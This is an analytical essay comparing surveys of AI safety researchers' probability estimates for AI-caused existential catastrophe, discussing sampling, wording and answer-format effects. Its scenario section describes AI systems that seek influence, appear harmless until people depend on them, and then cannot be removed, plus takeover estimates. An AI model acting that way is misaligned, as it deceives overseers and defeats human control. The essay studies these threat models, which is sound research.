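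More than 60% of the participants supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. That result is consistent with the view that technical research is not sufficient, but equally consistent with wanting more time for research. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the statement combined two different policies. Another used the published data and found support of about 55% among participants who had published a paper on alignment and about 75% among those who had not.

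The second reader had filled in the survey after seeing it in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a research programme then short of money, and was unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations. AE Studio replied that the camp had publicly asked for funds, which could explain the donations, and that only seven of 124 participants had reported involvement with it. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Berg and colleagues found that stricter inclusion criteria did not change their main results, and anyone can check this with the anonymised data and code in their *alignment survey dashboard*.

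Even so, AE Studio is generous in calling the respondents "top alignment researchers" on its website. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field. The company also has a stake in the answer, because it specialises in approaches that it thinks other researchers neglect and cites the "fewer than one in ten" figure on its home page as a reason for doing this work.

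Some researchers have since become much more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in further speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate for human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. On his new figures, further progress could reduce the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points.

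The essay *Alignment is not solved* gives a reason to doubt such confidence. Today's methods depend on people being able to understand what a model produces, and many will work less well once models do things people can no longer follow. The essay's example is hard tasks without clear-cut right answers, on which its team made little progress despite focusing on them for much of 2025.

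## The 2020 survey and its breakdown by scenario

Bensinger's questions leave out most catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems or fight a war that AI helped to cause. The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett includes them, and its main purpose was to find out which kind of catastrophe researchers think most likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), posted a week after Bensinger's results, explains why. The original accounts of AI catastrophe came from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Critics later attacked these accounts and other writers proposed alternatives, mostly in informal blog posts, and it was no longer clear which accounts the experts believed.

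### Who took part

Clarke and colleagues sent the survey to 135 researchers, of whom 75 (56%) responded. The recipients worked at about a dozen organisations or were independent researchers recommended by those organisations. MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy were on the list, as they were on Bensinger's. The others included AI Impacts, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal.

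The three researchers wanted respondents who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. This condition makes sense because a respondent who repeats a colleague's figure adds no new evidence. But it also favours people who thought the subject was worth their time.

Nobody on the three-person team had experience with surveys. To improve the questions, they held about ten calls in which a tester filled in the survey while thinking aloud. The number of calls was limited because the field was small and the best testers were people they would have liked as respondents. They also promised respondents that only the team would see the raw answers, so outsiders have only summary figures.

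### Catastrophes "due to AI"

After Bostrom's definition, the survey defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covered catastrophes that AI caused directly, those that would not have happened without AI as a risk factor, and cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. In the last case, nobody has to die and no AI system has to misbehave. Clarke suspected that some respondents still read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", since people often skip clarifications.

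A reader on LessWrong pointed out that a catastrophe could count as "due to AI" even if AI played no part in it. Suppose that nobody has built AGI by 2050, and that a nuclear war that year destroys humanity's prospects. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, the catastrophe counts, because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. Schuett conceded that the criticism was justified, but guessed that most participants had not thought of these cases and that the results were probably not much distorted. In the LessWrong discussion, one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include them.

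Another reader objected that the question adds the risk of too much AI to the risk of too little. Someone who hears that experts put the total at 10% cannot tell whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it. The team answered that different decisions about AI would have averted the catastrophe in either case, and that they were studying what might go wrong, not what to do about it. This is a reasonable defence of the scenario questions but a weaker one of the overall probability, which people usually quote as the risk *from* AI.

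### The overall probabilities

The published post does not include the overall probabilities. Clarke gave them in a comment under Bensinger's results on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| If longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists do no further safety or governance work | 32% | 25% |

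Clarke expected the full results to come out that week. The team instead published an abbreviated version, with a notice that they might release the rest later and would share it with people who explained why they needed it. Scott Alexander had seen the full paper when he wrote about it in Astral Codex Ten, and his rounded medians agree with Clarke's. No full version appears to have come out since. The notice is still on the post, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, cites only the post.

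Alexander reports that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, which respondents chose from a list of percentages. The mean estimate for a catastrophe at any time is more than twice the median because a minority gave very high answers.

The 50-year question ran to 2070, also Carlsmith's cut-off. The median answer of 5% equals his original estimate, although the survey counted many more kinds of catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, the means imply that respondents on average put about 12 percentage points of the risk before 2070 and 11 after it.

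The last row of the table comes from a question about a hypothetical world in which AI safety and governance receive no further money or work from people who share the ideas of "longtermism", "effective altruism" or "rationality", and nothing else important changes. These three overlapping movements had supplied much of the field's money and staff. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and rationalists are a community that grew up around LessWrong and tries to reason better.

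The mean risk is 32% in the imaginary world, 9 points higher than in the real one, so respondents on average expected the future work of these movements to remove a little over a quarter of the risk. The median falls much further, from 25% to 10%, but subtracting medians can mislead. The difference in means is the better guide, provided that the same people answered both questions.

Even a one-quarter reduction in risk is a lot to expect from a small field. Burden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only hundreds of people worked on AI existential safety. The respondents were judging the value of their own profession, so a selection effect may have raised the figure. But the same answers imply that most of the risk, 23 of 32 percentage points, would remain despite these movements' future work.

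Alexander described the third figure as the risk if people make no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. That is too broad, because governments, companies and researchers outside the three movements continue their work in the hypothetical scenario. Bensinger's question about safety research concerned a huge effort beyond the expected one, whereas answers to the 2020 question show how much risk respondents thought the expected effort would prevent.

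### The five scenarios

For the scenario questions, respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, and of "other scenarios". Clarke and colleagues chose the five that had been most prominent in earlier discussions.

The "Superintelligence" scenario takes its name from Bostrom's 2014 book. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. The system need not hate anyone. Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of a system whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and prevents people from interfering because interference would reduce the number of paperclips. Alexander gives two reasons why such a system might arrive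 suddenly. AI systems slightly better than humans might speed up further progress, or intelligence might increase so easily with computing power that five times as much would produce a mind far beyond any human's. The survey team came to regard the scenario's name as a mistake because the book describes many other scenarios.

Two scenarios come from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes a two-part alternative to a sudden takeover by one powerful, malicious system. Paul Christiano thought such a takeover was probably not how things would go wrong.

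Part 1 is about goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase a company's profits than to give its customers something valuable. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the measure. A police force run this way might hide its failures and suppress complaints. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to understand. Because people do get richer for some time, there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The survey described the outcome as humanity permanently losing "some influence" over the future.

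In Part 2, training produces AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps the systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence will perform well so that people use and trust it. Rewarding systems that seem harmless does not solve the problem, because seeming harmless then becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems behave well until people depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a series of failures, after which the influence-seeking systems remain and nobody can remove them. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope was that developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it could scheme in this way. In the survey's version, humans become extinct or permanently lose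 all influence over the future.

In the war scenario, AI makes a war worse, and the resulting catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI. The immediate cause is people deliberately using AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons. Alexander suggests that a country with a military lead in AI might attack before others catch up, or that its rivals might strike first because they expect this. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. Burden and colleagues mention better sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons as possible causes.

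The last scenario is intentional misuse. Alexander's examples are terrorists with new superweapons, a dictatorship that can predict and crush all dissent, and billionaires who become a permanent ruling class. The survey excluded misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI, to avoid double counting.

### Similar medians, different opinions

The five scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. These averages might suggest that researchers thought the five scenarios about equally likely and had no strong opinions about which would happen.

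Individual respondents divided the probability unevenly among the six options. Someone who had no idea might give each option about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. About half gave 5% or less to at least two. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Averages can hide disagreement of this kind. The table below shows three invented groups of six people answering the same question. The last column gives the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a person's answer and the group's mean.

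| Group | Mean for each option | Median for each option | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives each option an equal share | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| Each person gives a different option 50% and the other five 10% each | 17% | 10% | 11 points |
| Each person gives a different option 100% and the other five nothing | 17% | 0% | 28 points |
| **The 2020 survey, five named scenarios** | **15–18%** | **10–12.5%** | **9–18 points** |

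The three groups can't be told apart by their means. In the second group, each person has a clear favourite that no one else shares, yet all six options have the same median. The 2020 results look more like this group than the other two. The real survey's deviations, which also cover "other scenarios", are well below the 28 points that complete division into six camps would produce.

The interquartile ranges, which are 15 to 31 percentage points wide depending on the option, support the same conclusion. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers runs from 5% to 20%, a fourfold difference.

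Respondents rated their confidence in their answers from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for being as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2, so some of the disagreement may have been guesswork that respondents would have revised after another day's thought. In the newsletter where he warned against citing Bensinger's numbers, Shah also gave the disagreement over scenarios as a reason not to take them too seriously.

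Respondents do not seem to divide into clear factions. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, the team found only weak correlations. They noted that the correlations might have been stronger if they had not told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Alexander saw a slight tendency for people to worry most about their own subject, with those in government and policy giving more weight to war and misuse, and those in technical work giving more to AI systems with the wrong goals. He estimated the difference from a graph as roughly 10% versus 15%.

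### Misaligned AI and everything else

"Superintelligence" and the two parts of Christiano's story all involve misaligned AI. Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for these three scenarios, and the median total was 50%. The three separate medians sum to less than 38%, again because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.

The survey supports a probability below 10% for human extinction from unaligned AI, because its 10% figure also covers war, misuse and futures in which humanity survives but wastes its potential. Alexander, however, concluded that even people who work on aligning AI put the probability of such extinction at about 10%. A respondent who answered 10% overall and gave half of it to the three misalignment scenarios would put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 5%, and the risk of extinction from it lower still. The published figures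 do not show how many respondents held this combination of views. The scenario results also count all respondents equally, whether they thought a catastrophe almost certain or gave it one chance in a thousand, so the results do not show which scenarios worried the most pessimistic respondents.

The large share for "other scenarios" has several possible explanations. Most of the scenarios that respondents described in comments had no public write-up, which Clarke and colleagues took as a reason to look for more scenarios. At least a few, however, were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the median of 50% probably understates how much of the risk people attributed to misaligned AI. Some catastrophes also met the survey's definition but fit none of the five named scenarios. For example, a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented does not fit the war scenario, which requires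 AI to have contributed. The five scenarios also leave out a future in which people keep control and mean well but still achieve far too little with AI.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence". Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents might have come to expect another scenario to happen first, rather than stopped believing in a sudden takeover. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, so people who joined the field earlier would have had few other scenarios to choose from. Learning of new ones could reduce the share they gave to "Superintelligence" even if it still seemed as plausible as before.

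A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum assigned each scenario to the field of work that would make it less likely, and calculated that the most difficult kind of alignment research was only about twice as important as work on cooperation. The team advised against such conclusions because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for instance, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely. The reader replied that uncertain estimates may still be the best available, and that the misalignment scenarios do not overlap much with war and misuse. The second point is reasonable, but the calculation also depends on how much each kind of work would reduce the risk, which the survey did not measure.

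### Overlapping scenarios and vague questions

Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The survey's definitions removed some of the overlap, for instance by excluding from Part 1 of Christiano's story any case in which Part 2 or the "Superintelligence" scenario also occurred. But Christiano saw no sharp distinction between systems that pursue a bad measure and systems that pursue something else, and he expected a sudden breakdown to grow out of the world described in Part 1. He also thought that with fast enough progress the same problems would arise inside a single AI lab, which would look much like "Superintelligence". A breakdown that began during a war could fit either Part 2 or the war scenario, depending on whether one blames the AI systems or the generals. The team had struggled with the overlap during testing, when they changed how they handled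 it at one tester's suggestion and the next tester wanted the old version.

In October 2021 Clarke wrote that the larger problem with the survey was asking for precise probabilities about vague ideas. Two people who give 10% to the same scenario may be imagining different events, and the organisers cannot tell from the answers. A related problem affected the questions about whether people worked in the field because of general or specific arguments about AI risk. Some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, so the team could draw no clear conclusions.

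The team also had not decided in advance how to analyse the answers. They wrote up their conclusions, heard from readers that these were flawed, and started again. Clarke thought this was a reason for some scepticism about the conclusions, though it matters much less for the plain averages. In hindsight, he would have asked more open questions, and several readers had found the answers to the two in the survey the most interesting part of the results. He also thought the team should have considered interviews, which would have let them check what people meant. With so few researchers in the field, interviewing a large share of them might have taken less time than perfecting the questionnaire.

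## Why the 2020 and 2021 surveys gave different answers

The 2020 question covered misuse and war as well as misalignment, while Bensinger's 2021 question covered only misalignment, so a person with consistent beliefs would have given a higher answer in 2020. Yet the median answer rose from 10% in 2020 to 30% nine months later, and the mean rose from 23% to 40%. When Sam Clarke compared the two surveys, he remarked that his team's 2020 figures should have been higher than Bensinger's.

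The gap grows if one tries to compare only the risk from misaligned AI. Someone who gave the 2020 survey's median answers for the total risk and for the share due to misaligned AI would put this risk at 5%, a sixth of Bensinger's median.

Chance cannot explain much of the difference between the surveys. On Bensinger's 2021 misalignment question, 79% of respondents answered above 10%, while in 2020 no more than half did, because the median was 10%. There is less than a 1% chance that two random samples of this size from one population would differ by that much. Opinions may have changed between August 2020 and May 2021, but nobody asked the same people the same question twice. Bensinger thought the field had become less pessimistic since 2017, which would make the higher 2021 estimates harder to explain.

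### MIRI's share of the respondents

Five of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021 worked at MIRI, against one of 43 in 2020. On the misalignment question the five had a mean of 80%. The 17 people who named no employer had a mean of 44.6%, and the 22 who named another employer had a mean of 27.8%. Weighting each group by its size gives the published mean:

(5 × 80 + 17 × 44.6 + 22 × 27.8) ÷ 44 ≈ 40%

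Without the five respondents, the mean is (17 × 44.6 + 22 × 27.8) ÷ 39, or about 35%, so they account for 5 of the 17 percentage points between the two surveys' means.

MIRI's influence on the 2021 mean may be larger, because some of the 17 respondents who named no employer may work there too. Those 17 averaged 44.6%. If they were a mix of MIRI staff who averaged 80% and other people who averaged 27.8%, five or six of them would have to be from MIRI. Everyone outside MIRI would then average about 28%, just 5 points above the 2020 mean. This is only a guess, but it is possible, since 17 MIRI researchers received the survey and only five identified themselves. In the 2020 survey, 32 of the 75 respondents also named no employer, and any MIRI staff among them would make the difference between the surveys harder to explain.

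Excluding MIRI staff closes little of the gap between the medians. The most thorough way to exclude them is to count only the 22 people who named another employer, and their median was still 26%, which leaves 16 of the 20 points. A few very high answers can't explain the remaining difference between 26% and 10%, because they have little effect on a median.

### Who else received the surveys

Bensinger wrote to people at OpenAI and to others who had recently left, while the 2020 team did not have OpenAI on its list. This difference does not explain why the 2021 figure was higher. The six respondents who named OpenAI had a mean of about 21% on the misalignment question, lower than the other groups, so excluding them raises the 2021 figure further.

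| Whose 2021 answers to count | People | Mean, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44 | 40% |
| Everyone except those who named MIRI | 39 | 35% |
| Those who named an employer other than MIRI | 22 | 28% |
| Those who named FHI, Open Philanthropy, CHAI or UC Berkeley | 16 | 30% |
| *For comparison: all respondents in 2020, all catastrophes due to AI* | *75* | *23%* |

The 16 people in the fourth row are the closest thing to a matched group, because both surveys went to their organisations.

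The 2020 list also included many smaller groups. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* names the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Partnership on AI among them. Bensinger expected such a list to contain fewer AI researchers and more people whose main concern is not advanced AI. He guessed that the 2020 respondents included more people who mostly worked on something else, such as biosecurity, but had once spent a day working out a careful estimate. He also guessed that his own respondents included more alignment researchers who had never thought much about forecasting.

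There is some evidence that the mix of respondents matters. In 2021 the ten people who did only governance or strategy work had a median of 16.5% on misalignment, less than half the median of those who did only technical work. A survey with more governance researchers should therefore have a lower median. But 16.5% is still higher than the 2020 median of 10%, so even a sample made up entirely of such people would not have closed the gap. The 2020 team has not published answers by field for the overall probability, so nobody outside it can properly calculate how much of the gap the mix explains.

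A researcher who had filled in the 2020 form suggested another effect of a broader list. People with less expertise tend to defer to what they think is the expert consensus. They know it mainly from published estimates, which may be too low because experts don't like to sound alarmist. This researcher felt odd answering 65% when they expected many respected colleagues to say 10%, but gave their real figures anyway. If others in that position moved towards 10%, the 2020 answers would partly reflect what people believed their colleagues thought. The published figures don't show how many did.

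### A list of options or an empty box

In 2020 respondents picked their probability from a list of 33 values. Fourteen were below 10%, the lowest being 0.0001%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger's 2021 survey let people type any number. He suspected that offering so many closely spaced low values in 2020 had made low answers look normal. The list also began with the lowest values, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

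The answer options in a survey can affect people's answers even on everyday questions. *Response alternatives* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1990) describes an experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. People do not remember each evening's viewing separately, so they estimate, using the scale as a guide. They assume that the researcher knows the usual range and that the middle of the scale is typical.

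Many people who estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe likewise have no existing answer to recall. But the theory only partly fits the 2020 result. The middle of the 33 options was 20%. If respondents took it as typical, the list could have drawn a person who would have typed 30% down to 20%, but it would also have drawn a person who would have typed 5% up. This effect alone seems unlikely to produce a median of 10%. Respondents did not simply drift towards the bottom of the list either, since the lowest answer that Scott Alexander reported was 0.1%, which means nobody picked the three smallest values.

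*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes a far larger effect. Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. The institute then showed the same people about ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the institute removed the smallest examples for a later group, several people chose the lowest number shown. Karger was unsure whether they were bad at small probabilities or just meant "very unlikely".

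When Karger described the experiment, the institute had not tried it on specialists. One of its staff, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect among experts because most of them already have considered views. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous. The experiment changed the examples and also switched from percentages to odds, and readers disagreed about which caused the effect. Both surveys of safety researchers used percentages, so only the part of the effect that comes from seeing small numbers could help explain the difference between them.

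The way a question is asked can affect even specialists' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Some questions gave a probability and asked for the year, while others gave a year and asked for the probability. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question and in the pilot studies. The research team had no way to tell which form was better, so it averaged the results.

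The answer list is therefore a credible cause of some of the difference, but the size of its effect is unknown because no one has given safety researchers both formats.

### Whether the 2021 survey was the unusual one

The explanations so far mostly concern what might have lowered the 2020 answers. Michael Aird, a researcher who kept a public database of estimates of existential risk, thought the 2021 answers needed explaining. He placed them about fourth highest among some 15 estimates of the risk from AI, above those of Toby Ord, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and the 2008 Oxford conference, and below those of the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Aird expected the 2021 answers to fall near the middle, since 44 people had responded and most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations.

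The comparison is rough. Aird (2020) warned in the database that most of the estimates do not cover exactly the same thing, and that the people who made them had probably seen one another's. Ord's 10%, for example, covered only the next hundred years, and the 2008 conference's 5% covered only extinction by 2100 through superintelligent AI. Estimates that influenced one another tend to cluster, so a new survey falling outside the cluster is less surprising.

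Bensinger proposed that optimists publish more because a high estimate does more harm to a researcher's reputation. Pessimists may also fear starting a panic or being accused of it. Aird replied that respondents to the 2020 survey, the 2008 conference poll and an earlier survey of machine learning researchers were also anonymous, and all three groups gave lower answers. The conference poll is old and the machine learning researchers are a different population, so only the 2020 survey is a strong counterexample. That survey is enough to show that reluctance to speak in public cannot explain the difference between the 2020 and 2021 results. The 2021 survey listed each answer, without names, in a public spreadsheet, while the 2020 team promised to keep its raw answers private, so caution about publicity should have lowered the 2021 figures more.

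Readers who guessed the results in advance had mostly expected lower numbers as well. Aird predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the safety-research question, but the results were 30% and 20%. He had assumed that MIRI staff would make up a quarter of the respondents and average 40%, and that everyone else would average 7%. Respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 70%, and those who named another employer averaged about 19%. He overestimated MIRI's share of the respondents who named an employer, but his prediction was still far too low because both groups gave higher answers than he expected.

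The closest forecaster guessed medians of 15% and 25% for the two questions, each 5 points too low. The largest miss was too high, with a guessed median of 64% for the question on safety research. Clarke guessed 5% for both medians, which was sensible for someone who had seen the 2020 answers, assuming the same people would answer narrower questions the same way.

### Wording, length and who was asking

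Clarke attributed the gap to a combination of wording, random noise and the effect of Bensinger being the one who asked. Some respondents in 2020 may have had only extinction in mind. Clarke also thought that Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" made the outcome sound more likely than "existential catastrophe" did, though the two were meant to describe much the same thing.

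Respondents' comments partly support him. In 2021, three people gave a second answer to the misalignment question based on a different reading, and these answers were 11 to 35 points lower than their first. Using the lower figures reduces the overall mean by only about one and a half points. But most respondents gave no second figure, so the full effect of the wording could be several times larger. Nobody counted how many people had extinction in mind in 2020, either.

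The questionnaires also differed in length. Bensinger thought his two questions might have attracted people who were busier, or less interested in the topic, than those who would work through five scenarios. The response rates offer little support for this idea, since a larger share of recipients completed the long survey than the short one.

Who ran the survey may also have affected the answers. Bensinger acknowledged that people who knew his views or had followed the forum argument may have moved their answers towards his. He could also see who had written at least some of the answers, because he removed respondents' names before publishing the spreadsheet. Aird listed these influences as the most likely explanations but would not have predicted so large an effect. Some answers from OpenAI were as low as 2%, so not everyone felt pressed to agree with Bensinger. Nothing else in the data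 tests whether his identity affected the answers.

### What would have separated the explanations

Later researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before it began, compared with 16.2% from AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years later, with an extra phrase in the question and a range to pick instead of a number to type. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

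Surveys could separate the possible causes by varying one thing at a time among people from one list. The 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction, so the organisers could compare answers to different wordings within one population. Clarke's team could have given half of its respondents the list of 33 options and the other half an empty box. With 75 respondents, this would probably have revealed an effect as large as the whole gap between the surveys, but not one a third of that size. Bensinger could have sent half of his invitations in the name of someone without a known opinion to test whether the person asking influenced the answers.

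An easier check needs no new survey, because the 2020 team knows which of its respondents named FHI, Open Philanthropy or CHAI. If those respondents had a mean of 30% or more, as their counterparts did in 2021, the results differed mainly because of who else received the 2020 survey. If their mean was nearer 20%, people from the same organisations gave lower answers to a broader question, and the cause must be the questionnaire, who sent it or which of their colleagues replied.

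## Surveys of one company or one gathering, 2008 to 2026

Clarke's team and Bensinger wrote to people at many organisations. Surveying everyone in one office or at one event is easier, because the surveyor already has their addresses and a reason for them to reply. However, an employer or host chose these respondents, who also chose to accept, and both choices can depend on what a person thinks about AI risk. The choice to accept can strongly affect the results on its own, as the high answers from the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggest.

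People who share a workplace or a reading list also influence one another, so their answers are not independent. If they all make the same mistake, polling more of them will not reveal it.

### The Oxford conference of 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute announced its Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held from 17 to 20 July 2008, as a meeting of experts on many different risks. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion people, or cause human extinction before 2100. The table gives the median answers for seven of the eight kinds and for extinction overall.

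| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
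| **Any cause** | – | – | **19%** |

AI tied for the highest median for extinction with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of materials and machines atom by atom. The median for AI also fell unusually little as the number of deaths rose. It was half as large for extinction as for a million deaths, and the same for extinction as for a billion deaths. For a natural pandemic, the median for extinction was 1,200 times smaller than the median for a million deaths. Participants apparently thought that a superintelligent system that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

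The 5% figure combines two judgements that the form did not separate, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI before 2100 and what it would do if built. Someone could answer 5% because they thought the technology had a 10% chance of arriving and an even chance of killing everyone if it did, or because they were certain it would arrive and gave it a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people responded, and they left blank answers out of their medians, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. If 8 of 30 people had done so, the true median would lie about a third of the way up the remaining answers instead of halfway. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a risk a higher total probability when a form lists its parts one by one.

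Readers on LessWrong later disagreed about how much the result was worth. One thought that people who attend a conference on catastrophe are bound to give high estimates. Another replied that they may simply know the most facts. A third pointed out that most of them were experts on subjects other than AI, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. This makes the poll more interesting than its age suggests, because those experts had not staked their careers on AI being dangerous. The poll still had a selection effect, but it favoured concern about catastrophes in general.

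Some respondents advised policymakers not to fund AI and other emerging technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first. Several added a risk that the form had left out, a totalitarian world government.

### Conjecture's staff in 2023

Maris Sala polled colleagues at Conjecture in April 2023 for the *Conjecture internal survey*, and 23 people from different teams responded. Sala first asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Sala then asked for the probability of the same outcome from AI in general, including from people who use it to do harm.

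The median answer to the first question was 70% and the mean 59%. On the second question, which also counted misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody gave less than 10% on either question, and most people gave more than 60%. A few low answers pulled the mean below the median at Conjecture, whereas a few very high answers pulled it above the median in the 2020 and 2021 surveys.

Sala based the questions on earlier public surveys so that readers could compare the staff's answers with those of outsiders. When AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about loss of control in 2022, the median was 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Conjecture's median was 70%.

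One reader on LessWrong thought the results were weak evidence because they would have looked much the same whatever the true level of risk. The reader recalled that Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, put the chance of catastrophe at about 90% and had founded the company to do safety research in a world where advanced AI would arrive very soon. People who thought he was badly wrong would be unlikely to apply for a job there. The reader said that similar numbers from the staff of Facebook's AI laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

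This is a good reason not to raise one's own estimate because of Conjecture's. The survey is still useful to readers of the company's policy proposals, because it shows that the staff, and not only the chief executive, regard catastrophe as more likely than not.

Respondents complained most about the lack of a time limit, and Sala suspected that they had roughly this century in mind. One person rejected the premise of the questions. Sala also reports that one employee gave a higher probability to the second question than to the first, and attributes this to a misreading. But the second question is broader, so a higher answer is expected. Sala probably meant that the employee gave a lower probability to the second question, since a change in one person's answer could not have raised the mean by 12 points.

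The staff also estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The tool they used displayed the forecast of the prediction site Metaculus, which was 2031. Most of the 18 who answered chose 2030 or 2035. Sala thought the forecast had probably influenced them.

### The 2026 Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit on Existential Security. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 meeting and published only the 59 responses from people who agreed to publication. They acknowledged that this introduced a bias in addition to the one from the guest list. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the report on the results, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

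Attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34.1% |
| Interquartile range | 14–50% |
| Lowest and highest | 5% and 95% |
| Respondents at 70% or above | 9 of 59 |

The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above. The lowest answer, 5%, equals the median for AI at the Oxford conference.

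The question does not mention AI. One attendee thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 25% is therefore an estimate of total existential risk, or something close to it. Given who answered, AI probably accounts for most of it, but the published results don't show how much.

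Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One did not count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still have a major influence, even if humans as we know them are gone. Another counted only futures that preserve few or none of our values, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of them. A third thought that permanent disempowerment might not be bad, and put the probability of extinction below 10%. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today.

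Ana, the invented researcher from the first section, would answer 17% instead of 20% if she left out the takeovers that go well. It is also unclear whether she should count the dictator who uses AI to make a bad regime permanent, because nearly all of humanity would have lost control of its future but the dictator would not.

Estimates of extinction and disempowerment can differ by much more than Ana's do. In a comment under the results, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Together, the two figures imply about a 9% risk of extinction from a takeover in that period.

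### Timelines and priorities

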